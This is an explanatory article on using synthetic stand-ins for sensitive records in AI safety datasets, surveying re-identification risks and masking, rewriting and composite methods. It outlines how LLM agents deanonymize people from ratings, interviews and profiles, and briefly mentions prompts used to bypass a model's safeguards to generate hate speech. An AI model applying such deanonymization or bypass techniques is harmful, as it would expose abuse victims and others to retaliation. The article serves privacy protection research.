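# Replacing sensitive records with synthetic data in AI safety datasets

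## What is replaced, and why

A safety dataset is a collection of text that developers use to train or test how an AI system handles harmful content or people at risk. Hate speech filters and tests of how a chatbot responds to a user in crisis both depend on such datasets. The most direct material for them is real messages, conversations or case files. Because these records can expose or hurt the people in them, researchers and companies often replace them with artificial ones written by people or language models. Most of the technical literature calls these replacements synthetic data.

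Abusive posts on social media are the most familiar case. *Don't Augment, Rewrite?* (Casula, Leonardelli and Tonelli, 2024) includes a mild example, "This dude needs a tall glass of STFU", and a language model's paraphrase of it, which says the man is in "dire need of a nice, big dose" of the same thing. Rewriting means having a model paraphrase one real record in this way. Free generation starts from a description, label or persona instead and has no single source record.

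The Counter Trafficking Data Collaborative, which the UN's migration agency runs with several charities, pools case files on survivors of human trafficking. A file might describe a Ukrainian man aged 39 to 47 who was exploited in Russia, controlled through debt and registered in 2016. *Design of a Privacy-Preserving Data Platform for Collaboration Against Human Trafficking* (Edge, Yang and colleagues, 2020) uses this combination to demonstrate its software. The public now downloads synthetic records instead of the files. The 2025 release draws on the records of more than 222,000 survivors, according to *Towards synthetic data justice for development* (Ravn, 2025).

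Conversations with chatbots are harder to represent as rows in a table. In an invented example, someone asks for help wording a resignation letter, mentions a few messages later that they have not slept for four nights, and then writes that nobody would notice if they were gone. The full danger is clear only when the messages are read in sequence, and that same sequence could let a friend or employer recognise the person.

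### Training and testing

A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, such as "abusive" and "not abusive". A detector is a classifier that looks for harmful content. Developers train a detector on labelled examples, adjusting it until its outputs match the labels, and test it by counting its mistakes on labelled examples it has not seen. Chatbots are also trained and tested. *Guardians and Offenders* (2025), a survey of harmful content and language models, describes using generated harmful text to build detectors and to stress-test them.

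Synthetic data needs different qualities for training and testing. A detector may still learn to tell abuse from banter when its training examples are stilted, repetitive or wrong in their proportions, and if it doesn't, a test on real posts will reveal the failure. A synthetic test set has no such check, so if its examples are easier than real posts or leave out a whole kind of abuse, the score will look fine but be a wrong estimate of how the detector will do on real posts. Some data is also adequate for testing but not for training. A few hundred template sentences may be enough to expose one particular weakness but have far too little variety for a detector to learn from.

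*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) describes an experiment in which an image classifier was deliberately trained on synthetic pictures with correct labels and real pictures with wrong ones. The classifier performed poorly on real pictures, but anyone choosing between models using only synthetic pictures could not have detected this. Among models trained only on synthetic pictures, however, error on synthetic test pictures roughly indicated the size of the error on real ones. Synthetic test data may therefore be a fair guide in ordinary cases but useless for detecting the failures that testing needs to catch.

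### Reasons for substitution

Records about victims are replaced mainly to protect their physical safety. A trafficker who recognises someone from a rare combination of details can infer that the person spoke to caseworkers, and perhaps to the police. Edge and colleagues call this "not just a privacy risk, but a safety risk", since the trafficker may retaliate against the victim or the victim's family. People who write abusive posts face a lesser risk. Someone can find the author of a post by searching for its text, and Casula and colleagues warn that an abuse dataset could be used to profile and target users. Both are examples of re-identification, which means working out who a record is about after the names have been removed.

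The older remedy, deleting whatever looked identifying, lost a lot of data. The trafficking collaborative's earlier anonymisation discarded 40% of the records, and its staff also withheld many useful columns. IOM, the UN agency behind the collaborative, presents its synthetic data on more than 17,000 victims and their traffickers as a way to publish such information openly and safely.

Consent is a separate matter. Someone who answers a caseworker's questions has not agreed to appear in a dataset, and neither has someone who posts an insult. *A Study on Bias Detection and Classification in Natural Language Processing* (Evans, Moniz and Coheur, 2024) describes a collection of 13,023 accounts of sexism that victims and bystanders had shared with a public project. Its compilers kept the collection unpublished to respect the contributors' privacy. Synthetic records only partly solve the consent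 problem, because someone still has to process the real records to make them. Ravn argues that synthetic trafficking data still expose survivors as a group to policies based on the data, while moving further from their lived experience and leaving them little say. That seems right, and better privacy technology would not solve these problems.

Limits on resharing apply even where nobody is in danger. Platform terms and data-protection law both restrict the copying of posts, so many researchers publish only the posts' identification numbers, and others must download each post from the platform. Casula (2024), in *Rise and Pitfalls of Synthetic Data for Abusive Language Detection*, notes that Twitter, now X, made this harder when it changed its access arrangements in 2023. Synthetic records are easier to share, but some still carry restrictions. Lin, Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic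 Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services*, modelled 3,137 artificial notes on the files of a US housing agency, and each researcher who wants to use the notes must still obtain approval for a noncommercial project.

A dataset shared as post numbers also shrinks over time, because a number no longer retrieves its post once the user deletes it or the platform suspends the account. This affects posts of all kinds. *This Sample seems to be good enough!* (2022) puts the loss on Twitter at 6.1% within a day, 10.8% after ten days and about half after ten years. Abuse datasets can lose much more. Evans and colleagues looked up 127,491 numbers from three of them and found 45.6% of the posts unavailable. In one dataset, only 12 of the 1,970 entries labelled as racism remained, and suspended accounts explained 1,920 of the losses. In another, 2,411 of 7,210 posts of "benevolent" sexism (condescension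 that passes for praise) were still online, but most repeated one another, leaving 631 distinct texts. *It's Not Just Hate* (2022) estimates a loss of about a quarter of the tweets in its own dataset.

Decay does not always distort what remains. *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets* (Zubiaga, 2017) re-collected 30 general datasets, originally more than 147 million tweets, and found the surviving text still largely representative. Platforms also remove less hate than the racism figure might suggest. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) took a representative sample of one day's tweets from September 2022 and checked it five months later. Only 20.4% of the hateful tweets were gone, a rate barely above that for other tweets. So the damage probably depends on where a dataset's posts came from. If a few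 accounts wrote most of the posts under one label, a few suspensions can remove nearly all of that label's posts while the dataset as a whole still looks mostly intact.

Synthetic replacements stop a dataset from shrinking, because its makers can publish the text itself. But the replacements don't keep it current, because paraphrasing an old insult doesn't update it. Topics and phrasing online change quickly, and Casula notes that detectors trained on posts from one period do worse on posts from another.

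The remaining reason concerns the people who must read abusive material to label it, not the privacy of the people recorded. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) surveyed 160 moderators at one company. On a standard questionnaire, 24.4% showed moderate to severe distress, and about a third reached the score associated with clinical depression. Moderators who saw distressing content daily were worse off than those who saw it less often. This is consistent with the content causing harm, but a single survey cannot establish that it does.

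It is less clear that stand-ins spare people the distress of working with harmful text. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) collects reports of guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts among red-teamers, who have to play the abuser to make a model behave harmfully so that its developers can fix it. Asking people to write stand-ins by hand may just move the burden from the reader to the writer. Machine-written stand-ins spare people only to the extent that machines also label them. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, had a language model label 16,524 generated texts about identity groups, but they still read 900 themselves to check its accuracy and disagreed with its labels on 12.4% of those.

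### Scoring a detector

To compare a detector trained on stand-ins with one trained on real records, researchers need a common score. A false positive is a harmless item that the detector flags, and a false negative is a harmful item that it lets through. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful items that the detector flags. The F1 score combines them:

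F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. Many papers report macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each category (here "abusive" and "harmless").

Suppose a test set contains 800 harmless posts and 200 abusive ones, five of which mock disabled people. Detector A was trained on real posts, and Detector B on synthetic posts that happened to include no abuse of disabled people.

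| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Other abuse caught, out of 195 | 156 | 156 |
| Abuse of disabled people caught, out of 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Harmless posts flagged, out of 800 | 40 | 40 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| F1 for the abusive category | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.875 | 0.868 |

Detector B misses every post that mocks disabled people, yet its macro-F1 falls by only 0.007, which few readers of a results table would question. When Casula and colleagues retrained their abuse classifiers five times with different random starts, the standard deviation of macro-F1 ranged from 0.003 to 0.034, so a drop of this size can easily be noise. If the test set were also synthetic and left out the same posts, the two detectors would get identical scores. The example is artificial, but Casula and Tonelli (2024), in *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for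 Hate Speech Detection*, observe that real datasets have barely covered abuse over age or disability, and that detectors tend to be less accurate on the groups that appear least in their training data.

Whoever makes a set of stand-ins also chooses what proportion of it is abusive, which partly determines the precision measured in a test. In the example, one post in five is abusive, and Casula reports that most research datasets contain between 20% and 40% abuse. On Twitter, Tonneau and colleagues found that 0.29% of posts were hateful. At that rate, 100,000 posts would include 290 hateful ones. Detector A, with the same error rates as before, would catch 232 of them and also flag about 4,986 harmless posts. Recall would stay at 0.80, but precision would drop from 0.80 to roughly 0.04. Tonneau and colleagues had the same difficulty in practice, and none of the detectors they tried reached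 high precision and high recall together at any setting.

### Fidelity

Fidelity is how closely results from stand-ins match those the real records would give for a stated use. Technical papers often use the word more narrowly. Both *Copula-Based Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) and *Evaluating Differentially Private Generation of Domain-Specific Text* (2025) use "fidelity" only for statistical resemblance to the original data. They call practical usefulness "utility" and measure it by training a model on synthetic data and testing it on real data. Resemblance is a poor measure of fidelity in the wider sense, because stand-ins can be easy to tell from real records and still work for the intended use.

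How faithful synthetic records are depends on their use. The artificial case notes made by Lin and colleagues were fairly faithful for training one classifier, which predicted a client's most urgent need. Tested on 6,254 real notes, it reached 83% of the macro-F1 that the researchers took as the ceiling for training on real notes. Training on notes from a simple one-line prompt reached 51%, but there were far fewer of those notes. With equal numbers, the gap shrank to five percentage points.

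The same notes do much worse as a sample of people's lives. Lin and colleagues counted how many real clients had an artificial client with a similar history. Among clients with more than one note, 4.3% had a match, compared with 18.6% when the artificial clients were replaced by an equally small sample of real ones. Among clients with a single note, the figures were 26.3% and 31.7%. A test of whether a system can follow a case through months of setbacks would miss most real clients' histories if it relied on these notes.

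Machine-written hate speech has a different gap, because some models refuse to write it. Three of the nine models that Becker and colleagues prompted produced no hate speech. In the earlier study they were repeating, GPT-3.5, an older language model, produced 1,079 hateful texts. This time it produced 455, because only one of the two prompts meant to bypass its safeguards still worked. A test set made this way contains only the hate speech that models still produce, which may not resemble what people post.

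## How people are identified after names are removed

Deleting the names from a record leaves the exact words, dates, job, town, and spelling habits, any of which can identify a person. A sentence may turn up in a search engine, a pattern of dates or ratings may match another dataset, a writing style may match signed work, and several vague details may together fit only one person.

### Searching for a quotation

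People rarely write the same dozen words in the same order, so searching online for a sentence from a public post often brings up the post, with the username and everything else its author has published under it. Ayers, Caputi and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Don't quote me* with 112 health papers that used Twitter posts. Eighty-one of the papers quoted at least one tweet, and for 68 of those 81 the search led to an account holder. Only one of the 112 reported getting consent to disclose identifying information.

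Some researchers reword what they quote for this reason. In *Disguising Reddit sources and the efficacy of ethical research*, Reagle (2022) tested whether rewording works, using 22 published reports about Reddit. Three quoted posts word for word and 19 claimed to have reworded them. Reagle found original posts for all three verbatim reports and for 11 of the 19 reworded ones. Across all the reports, Reagle located 38 of 41 sources quoted verbatim and about 53 of 135 reworded ones. Reagle did not take the further step of naming the people who wrote the posts, so these figures don't measure re-identification.

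Some disguises failed because the reports barely changed the quotations. One added a single adjective to a 20-word phrase, and another changed only the punctuation. One author reworded the posts enough that search engines could not find them but printed the thread titles, which led Reagle to the posts. Naming a single forum and year also made searching much easier, while the disguises worked in all three reports that drew on a dozen or more forums. Reagle also found deleted posts that were the sources of quotations in four reports, because an outside archive of Reddit had kept copies.

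Three of the authors Reagle interviewed had tested their rewording by searching for it. Two had hidden all their sources. The third had searched Google without limiting the results to Reddit. Reagle added that limit and found 12 of the 17 sources in that author's report.

Software can also reword quotations to disguise their source. Reagle and Gaur (2022), in *Spinning words as disguise*, put ten quotations from posts marked as fiction through two commercial programs that spammers use to disguise copied web pages. Google searches for the reworded versions failed to find at least eight of the ten originals. But the programs damaged the text, and one turned "Your parents are toxic" into "Your moms and dads are hazardous".

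Rewording works best against search engines that match words. Many newer search systems rank texts by meaning, which a faithful paraphrase preserves. *Towards Effective Paraphrasing for Information Disguise* (2023) describes a method that repeatedly changes words and phrases to lower the original post's rank in such a system, while checking that the meaning stays the same. The researchers tested it on a research search system because Google limits automated queries, so their results may not carry over to the engines a curious reader would use.

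Current practice combines software and hand editing. *HelpBench* (2026), a test of chatbots' advice on privacy and safety, used a language model to rephrase questions from Reddit, then edited each one by hand to change or remove names, ages and other details where possible. On average, the new questions shared only about 4% of their three-word sequences with the originals. That should prevent an exact-text search from finding the original posts, but it is weak evidence about whether a search by meaning would find them.

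### Linking a record to another dataset

Even if no sentence in a record is public, the record can identify someone when it overlaps with another dataset that includes names. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that postcode, birth date and sex could together single out 87% of Americans.

In the best-known case, Netflix released the film ratings of nearly half a million subscribers in 2006 for a competition to improve its recommendations, replacing their names with numbers. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov then showed that they could match anonymous subscribers to people who had rated films publicly on IMDb.

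The method starts from a few ratings that the attacker already knows and compares them with every record in the release. A record gains points for each film on which the rating and date roughly agree, and films that fewer people have rated earn more points. Each film's weight is one divided by the logarithm of the number of people who rated it, so a film with 50 ratings counts about three times as much as one with 100,000. If the best record is not clearly ahead of the runner-up, the method gives no answer, because an attacker who always guesses will often name the wrong person.

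Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated the attack with AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and carry out tasks in steps. They picked 1,000 Netflix users at random and treated two to eight of each user's ratings as what the attacker knew. To imitate faulty memory, they changed half of those ratings by one star and shifted the dates by up to 21 days. The agents had only a plain description of what to compare, with no formula designed for the task.

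With two known ratings, the sparsest setting, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 picked the right record for 79.2% of users, compared with 56.0% for the classical method. This slightly overstates the agent's advantage, because that version of the classical method tolerated date errors of only 14 days, and allowing the full 21 days raised its result to 60.2%. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 picked the right record for 53.3% of users, with large differences between samples. With eight known ratings, every method scored above 97%. The correct record was always in the pool of 1,000, which a real attacker could not count on. The skill required may have changed more than the accuracy, since specialists once had to design the attack and GPT-5 needed only a description of the task.

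### Matching writing style

People tend to reuse the same words, punctuation and subjects when they write. Software can turn a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts, and then look for the closest match among texts by known authors.

Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?*, applied this to conversations with AI systems. They used WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and SWE-Chat, which records programmers working with coding agents. They treated the most recent quarter of each dataset as anonymous conversations and the rest as the histories of known users. They counted a user as re-identified if the software correctly linked at least one of that user's anonymous conversations to their history.

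The software correctly linked roughly 50–75% of the SWE-Chat users who had a known history, but there were only about 30 of them. For WildChat, it linked at most about 10% of some 500 to 1,500 such users. Random guessing stayed below 5% for SWE-Chat and 1% for WildChat. In both cases the researchers set the software to wrongly link no more than 10% of users who had no history, which is a generous limit. With 1,000 users who had a known history and 5,000 who did not, software performing at the WildChat rate would correctly link 100 users and wrongly link up to 500.

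Some of these matches probably reflect subject more than style, since a programmer may work on one project for months. Two rewriting tools, one that made every message more uniformly formal and another that removed identifiers and quirks such as emoji, made almost no difference. Pham and colleagues used the version of WildChat without toxic conversations, so their benchmark does not directly measure the risk to people whose abusive messages appear in a red-team corpus, a collection of red-teamers' attempts and the model's replies.

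Meisenbacher, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) studied hateful posts in *Introducing the Privacy-HSD Trade-off*. They trained hate speech detectors on Reddit comments and tweets, and took the internal numbers each detector computed for a post. They then used a second, simpler program to try to guess who wrote the post from those numbers, choosing from a fixed list of frequent posters.

| Share of posts with the author guessed correctly | 25 Reddit authors | 50 Reddit authors | 10 Twitter authors |
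|---|---|---|---|
| Always naming the most frequent author | 8.2% | 4.5% | 53.1% |
| Using the language model before hate speech training | 40.7% | 25.4% | 84.0% |
| Using the trained detector | 39.8% | 21.7% | 88.2% |
| Using a detector trained on posts with names masked | 39.0% | 19.2% | 83.5% |

The traces of authorship were clear, but the underlying language model already picked up most of them before it was trained on hate speech, and on Reddit that training slightly weakened them. The Twitter figures are also high partly because three people wrote 97% of the tweets in the sample. When Meisenbacher and colleagues trained a separate program to guess authors directly from the text, it scored 19.0% on the 25 Reddit authors, barely above the 16.0% for always naming the most common author. A few short comments on their own may therefore reveal little about who wrote them.

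Masking names hardly helped because identification did not depend on them. A much harsher method, rewriting each comment with random changes, cut correct guesses for the 25 Reddit authors to 4.8%. But the hate detector trained on that text was right only 70% of the time, about what it would have scored by calling every comment harmless. Deleting the 40% of words that mattered least for recognising hate balanced privacy and accuracy far better. Correct author guesses fell to 16.7% and the detector's accuracy stayed at about 90%, although the remaining text was hard to read. The same deletion reduced the detector's performance much more on the tweets.

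### Combining weak clues

Suppose an interview shows that the speaker lives in a city of one million adults, works as a dental nurse, has twins and moved from abroad last year. Say that one adult in 1,000 there is a dental nurse, one in 50 has twins and one in 100 arrived last year. If these facts are unrelated, the expected number of people who fit all three is:

1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/50 × 1/100 = 0.2

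Usually nobody would match all three facts by chance, so anyone who does is probably the speaker. None of the facts is an identifier, and software that removes names would leave all three in place.

Investigators have always been able to identify people from details in their writing, but it took them hours. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes how language models now do it. A model reads everything a person has written and lists their likely traits. It then searches for candidates who share those traits, compares the best few in detail, and gives a name only if it is confident enough. The researchers took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their own LinkedIn pages, removed names and direct identifiers from their profiles, and asked an agent with web access to identify them. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly,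 at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. These users were not trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues say that most pseudonymous accounts would be harder to identify.

In December 2025 Anthropic published transcripts of 1,250 interviews in which its AI interviewer asked professionals, including 125 scientists, how they used AI. The company had redacted some details, but the transcripts have since become a common target for re-identification. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, had a model pick out the 24 interviews with scientists that mentioned a publication, then used an agent to search for each one. The agent found the publication in six cases. Li could uniquely identify only some of these six scientists, such as those who had described a single-author thesis, because a paper with several authors only narrows the search. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less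 than 50 cents.

Li noticed that the interviewer's follow-up questions made some people easier to identify by drawing out more details of their projects. The same could happen when a chatbot asks a distressed user to say more. Anthropic told Li that participants had agreed to the release of their transcripts, and called its redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

Lermen et al. and Ko et al. also tried to identify the scientists from their interviews, and *AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) searched all 1,250 interviews. Ko et al. also tested search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006 and ChatGPT conversations with names, email addresses and file paths masked. Much of the variation in these results comes from how the researchers chose each sample.

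| Study | Records attacked | How they were chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues | 338 Hacker News profiles | Users had linked their LinkedIn pages | 226 people identified |
| Li | 24 interviews | Scientists mentioned a publication | 6 linked to specific works |
| Lermen and colleagues | 33 interviews | Scientists discussed past research | 9 people identified |
| Wen and Li | 1,250 interviews | Whole dataset | 43 matches |
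| Ko and colleagues | 40 AOL search histories | Repeated mentions of the same places, jobs or interests | 10 people identified |
| Ko and colleagues | 30 ChatGPT conversations | Judged relevant to privacy, from 1,916 sessions | 1 person identified |

The re-identification rate is 25% among interviews that mention a publication and 3.4% across the whole interview dataset. Neither figure measures the general risk of re-identification, because scientists' public records are unusually searchable and the researchers could count only people whose identities public evidence confirmed. The ChatGPT case is the closest to a typical chatbot log. The agent correctly identified one person in that case, from a group of at most 12 possible users. The researchers could confirm the match because they knew who was in the group.

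Outside such cases, nobody can count how many people an attack missed or misnamed without knowing who they really were. Wen and Li therefore made 822 artificial interviews about real people. They started with people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum and gathered details from the web pages those people had linked. A language model wrote an interview around each set of details, and reviewers removed direct identifiers. The best of 15 combinations of model and settings named the right person for 48.3% of the interviews. Artificial text can therefore still point to a real person if its writer used that person's details.

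Three of the models could name 15–28% of the people without web search, from what they had learned in training. Cutting off internet access would therefore reduce this kind of attack but not stop it.

### What masking and rewriting achieve

Wen and Li next tested defences on 143 of their interviews, all of which at least one of 12 attackers had already identified. They began with standard software that masks names of people, places and organisations. At least one attacker still identified 85.3% of the 143, the same share the best attacker achieved alone. The average attacker's success fell from 75.1% to 62.0%. Masking therefore did little to protect people who were already identifiable, but the identification rate for interviews in general would be lower than 85.3%.

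Paraphrasing the masked text lowered the average to 45.9%. Removing the phrases that a specially trained model rated most revealing lowered it to 35.1%. Replacing true details with plausible false ones lowered it to 34.2% and prevented every attacker from identifying the person in 44 of the 143 interviews. But some models detected that the false details contradicted the rest of the text, attributed the contradictions to transcription errors, and still named the right person.

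The percentages also don't measure how these defences affect the data's usefulness. If a safety dataset records how a crisis unfolded, false details may change the facts that a detector needs to learn. Instructing the attacking model to respect privacy leaves the text unchanged, and it gave the lowest average, 21.6%. But it offers little protection once a dataset is public, because an attacker can choose a model and leave the instruction out.

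AI models are also getting better at identifying people. On the same 143 interviews before any masking, GPT-4.1 Mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025, identified 42.0% of the people when it could search the web. GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95.1%. Later models may be able to identify people in a dataset that today's models cannot, and the publisher cannot recall copies already released.

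### Why victims' accounts are especially exposed

All these attacks assume an attacker who doesn't know the victim, but the person most likely to harm a victim may be a partner, relative or trafficker who was there for the events described. Consider an invented message to a crisis service: "He took my keys again after my sister's wedding, so I slept at the neighbour's, the one with the greyhounds." The man who took the keys would recognise this message at once, although a stranger could do almost nothing with it. Removing every name would not prevent this, because he already knows the names.

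The details that identify the writer often also make the account useful. The keys and the word "again" help distinguish a pattern of control from a single quarrel, and a domestic abuse detector has to learn from such signs. Replacing the sentence with "my partner restricted my movements" protects the writer better, but few people in danger write that way.

An abuser also has an easier task than the agents in most of these experiments, because the abuser starts with a known person and looks for their record, while the agents started with a record and had to search for its owner among everyone on the internet. Lermen and colleagues, who mention a stalker seeking a victim as one threat, tested the abuser's kind of search by starting from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looking for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts with identifiers removed. When set so that 99% of its answers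 were right, their method found 45.1% of these people, compared with 0.1% for an adaptation of the Netflix attack. These were again people who had linked the two accounts themselves.

The same researchers measured how much each extra shared detail helps to link two profiles of the same person. They split the posts of 9,781 Reddit users into two profiles, one from a general film forum and the other from more specialised ones, and tried to match them using only opinions about films. The method matched 3.1% of users whose profiles had one film in common and 48.1% of those whose profiles had ten or more. Someone who has lived with the writer of a written account may recognise far more than ten details in it.

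Knowing whom to look for helps some models identify a person, but not all. Ko and colleagues built 60 pairs of small artificial tables, each pair with exactly one person in common. Naming that person, instead of asking for anyone who appeared in both tables, raised the success rate from 48% to 72% for OpenAI's o4-mini and from 92% to 98% for Claude 4.5. GPT-5 stayed at 85%. Each table had only ten rows, so knowing the name saved little searching. The attacker also had no private memories of the person, which are the main advantage of a relative or abuser. Tests that rely on public evidence probably understate the danger from relatives and abusers.

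Readers can identify people from context even when the text has been carefully altered. Reagle recalls a 1990s study whose authors disguised the names of people on a sexual abuse forum but kept the forum's name and the date and time of the posts. Anyone who suspected that a family member wrote there would have known where and when to look. False details may not prevent identification either, since someone who remembers the events could treat a wrong town or age as a mistake, as some of the models did.

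A wrong identification can also do harm. In Wen and Li's experiment, when models had the correct person in their search results but still gave a wrong answer, they named another specific person 81.6% of the time. A suspicious partner who draws the wrong conclusion from a published account could retaliate against someone who never contacted a crisis service.

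## How stand-ins are made and checked

Methods for making stand-ins differ mainly in how much of the real record they keep. The table below shows how five of them might alter a message to a support service's chatbot. The message and its altered versions are invented, so they illustrate the methods rather than the output of any particular program.

| Method | Text |
|---|---|
| Real record | Hi, it's Marta again. Since I dropped to three days at Hobbs Bakery in March, my brother Tom has kept my bank card and given me £20 every Friday. Last week Tom gave me nothing because I'd gone to choir. It's not a big deal, just wondered if it's normal lol |
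| Redaction | Hi, it's NAME again. Since I dropped to three days at ORGANISATION in DATE, my brother NAME has kept my bank card and given me £20 every DATE. Last week NAME gave me nothing because I'd gone to choir. It's not a big deal, just wondered if it's normal lol |
| False identifiers | Hi, it's Joanne again. Since I dropped to three days at Pellow Foods in June, my brother Kevin has kept my bank card and given me £20 every Tuesday. Last week Kevin gave me nothing because I'd gone to choir. It's not a big deal, just wondered if it's normal lol |
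| Rewriting | Hello again. I work fewer hours now, and since then my brother has looked after my debit card and handed me a small allowance each week. He skipped it last week after I went to my singing group. It's probably fine, but is this usual? |
| Composite of three messages | My cousin has had my bank card since my hours were cut. I get £20 on Fridays, but nothing if I've been out with friends. When I asked for the card back, my cousin said I'd only waste the money. |
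| Free generation | I feel so trapped. My brother controls all my money and won't let me have a bank card. He gets angry when I see my friends. I don't know where to turn. |

A charity might use the real message to train a detector of financial abuse. The clearest warning signs in the message are that Tom keeps the card and that he withholds money after Marta goes out. Marta has also written before, and she plays the problem down. A stranger trying to find her would start with the names, the bakery and the month, but Tom would recognise the message even if all of those were removed.

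### Redaction and false identifiers

Redaction software looks for names, organisations, dates and similar details and replaces each with a label for its category. Everything else stays, including the choir and the £20, so Tom would recognise this version as easily as the original. The labels also remove some meaning. "Every DATE" hides the weekly routine, and a reader can't be sure that the NAME who withheld the money is the brother. In *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers*, Osborne, Trotter and colleagues (2025) add that redacted text may be harder to learn from, because it looks different from the text a trained model will process in use.

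Redaction software also misses some identifiers. If it missed the second "Tom", the name would stand out among the labels. Realistic false details make such mistakes harder to notice, an approach medical researchers call "hiding in plain sight". Osborne and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which human readers failed to spot about 70% of the real identifiers left among false ones. But an attacker who trained software on the released notes could expose about two-thirds of the real ones.

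The usual practice is to give each real name one false name and use it throughout a record. A note that mentions Sandy six times would then mention Sara six times. If the software missed one mention, an attacker would see five Saras and one Sandy and could guess which name was real. Osborne and colleagues tried, in effect, flipping a coin at each mention to decide whether to keep the last false name or draw a new one. In their example the six mentions became Sara, Sara, Ann, Maria, Maria and Maria, so a leftover Sandy would look like another false name.

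Osborne and colleagues tested the idea on 3,617 hospital notes by simulating software that overlooked a fixed share of the most revealing identifiers, such as patients' names and record numbers. They counted any miss as a leak when the method used a single consistent false name. For the coin flip, they counted a leak only if the misses outnumbered the appearances of the most common false name. When the software overlooked 0.1% of identifiers, 27.1% of notes leaked under the consistent method and 0.1% under the coin flip. The consistent method's rate was so high because half the notes contained at least 224 of these identifiers, and even very accurate software often missed at least one. The results depend on this statistical definition of a leak, and they say the method still needs testing against more sophisticated attackers.

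Names that change midway through a record could do more damage to a safety dataset than to hospital notes. Osborne and colleagues found that a model trained to judge whether a medical detail concerned the patient or someone else did no worse with changing names, scoring 0.914 on the original notes and 0.927 on the altered ones. But if the coin flip turned Tom into Kevin in one sentence and Paul in the next, Marta's message would describe two men, one who keeps her card and one who withholds her money, and the pattern of control would be harder to see.

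Both kinds of false name leave the rest of the story unchanged. Osborne and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-3 identified the person in 72.6% of short descriptions of 20 celebrities. After the experimenters replaced the identifiers consistently, GPT-3 identified none, but a reworded prompt brought the figure back to 69.4%. The software Osborne and colleagues built can't replace unique phrases such as "governor's wife" or the details of a strange accident, so a person has to remove them.

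A replacement name can also change what a message means. *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research* describes a hospital system that replaces names with ones that match the original's gender but not its ethnicity. That may be harmless in a note about a knee operation. But in a message that mocks someone's Polish surname, changing the surname to "Smith" would remove the reason the message is hateful.

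### Rewriting and composites

Rewriting Marta's message removes the names and exact phrases, but the brother, the card and the singing group remain, and Tom would probably still recognise them. The most serious loss for a detector in the version above is the change from "kept" the card to "looked after" it, which makes what Tom did sound like a favour. Rewriting also can't supply a kind of case that the real records lack. Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, give this as the main limit of all methods that transform existing text.

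A composite merges several people's accounts into one. The example in the table combines Marta's message with two others, so the cousin and the refusal to return the card come from different people. Social scientists use composites to publish sensitive interviews. Willis's *The use of composite narratives to present interview findings* sets out unusually exact rules for making them. Willis interviewed 14 current and former British MPs about climate change and turned the interviews into four characters, each based on three or four people. Every quotation was verbatim, and every other detail came from one of the interviews. Willis also avoided guessing at anyone's motives or feelings.

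Mixing accounts prevents someone from being identified by a combination of facts, as the dental nurse was, because no single person fits them all. Verbatim quotes can still identify people. A quote from a public post is easy to trace with an online search, unlike a sentence from Willis's private interviews. Willis notes that another researcher, Annette Markham, made composites of online material for this reason. *Narratives about Breaking the Cycle of Intergenerational Violence in Families* merges parents' accounts into composites but keeps their own words, translated into English, so a relative who remembered the events might still recognise a sentence.

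Composites also tend to lose unusual events. McElhinney and Kennedy (2022), in *Enhancing the collective, protecting the personal*, review the method and recommend it for subjects such as sexual harassment, where people may otherwise refuse to take part. In one of their examples, a study of teachers accused of sexual abuse, Piper and Sikes invented characters, settings and dialogue but left out some events that were too unusual to disguise. Leaving such events out of a safety dataset would remove rare forms of abuse, which a detector is already likely to miss.

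A composite can mislead even if every detail in it is true. Many of the MPs told Willis about doubts or worries, and Willis could have combined these into one timid newcomer, overwhelmed by the job. But all 14 were fairly self-assured, so no such person existed. A detector trained on composites might likewise learn combinations of warning signs that occur in no real case. It would also have fewer examples to learn from, since 1,000 case files would produce only about 250 to 330 stand-ins if each combined three or four records.

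### Free generation

In free generation, a developer gives a model a label, such as "financial abuse by a relative", and the model writes a message that fits it. Marta's details can't appear unless the model learned them in training or the developer put her message in the prompt as an example. Developers can also train the model on real records with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect what the model writes.

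The generated message in the table lacks most of what makes Marta's hard to classify. Its writer states the problem in the second sentence and is plainly distressed, while Marta mentions a £20 allowance and adds "lol". A detector trained on hundreds of such messages might flag messages with words like "trapped" and "controls" and miss hers.

Apartsin and Aperstein, who survey synthetic medical conversations, warn that simple prompts tend to produce stereotyped phrasing. They describe several ways to get more variety:

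- Developers can list the situations they want and generate messages for each, which gives them control over coverage but takes a lot of work.
- Two models can act out a conversation, although they may drift from the facts or settle on easy cases.
- A model can criticise and revise the drafts, but if it has the same blind spots as the writer, it will approve the writer's mistakes.

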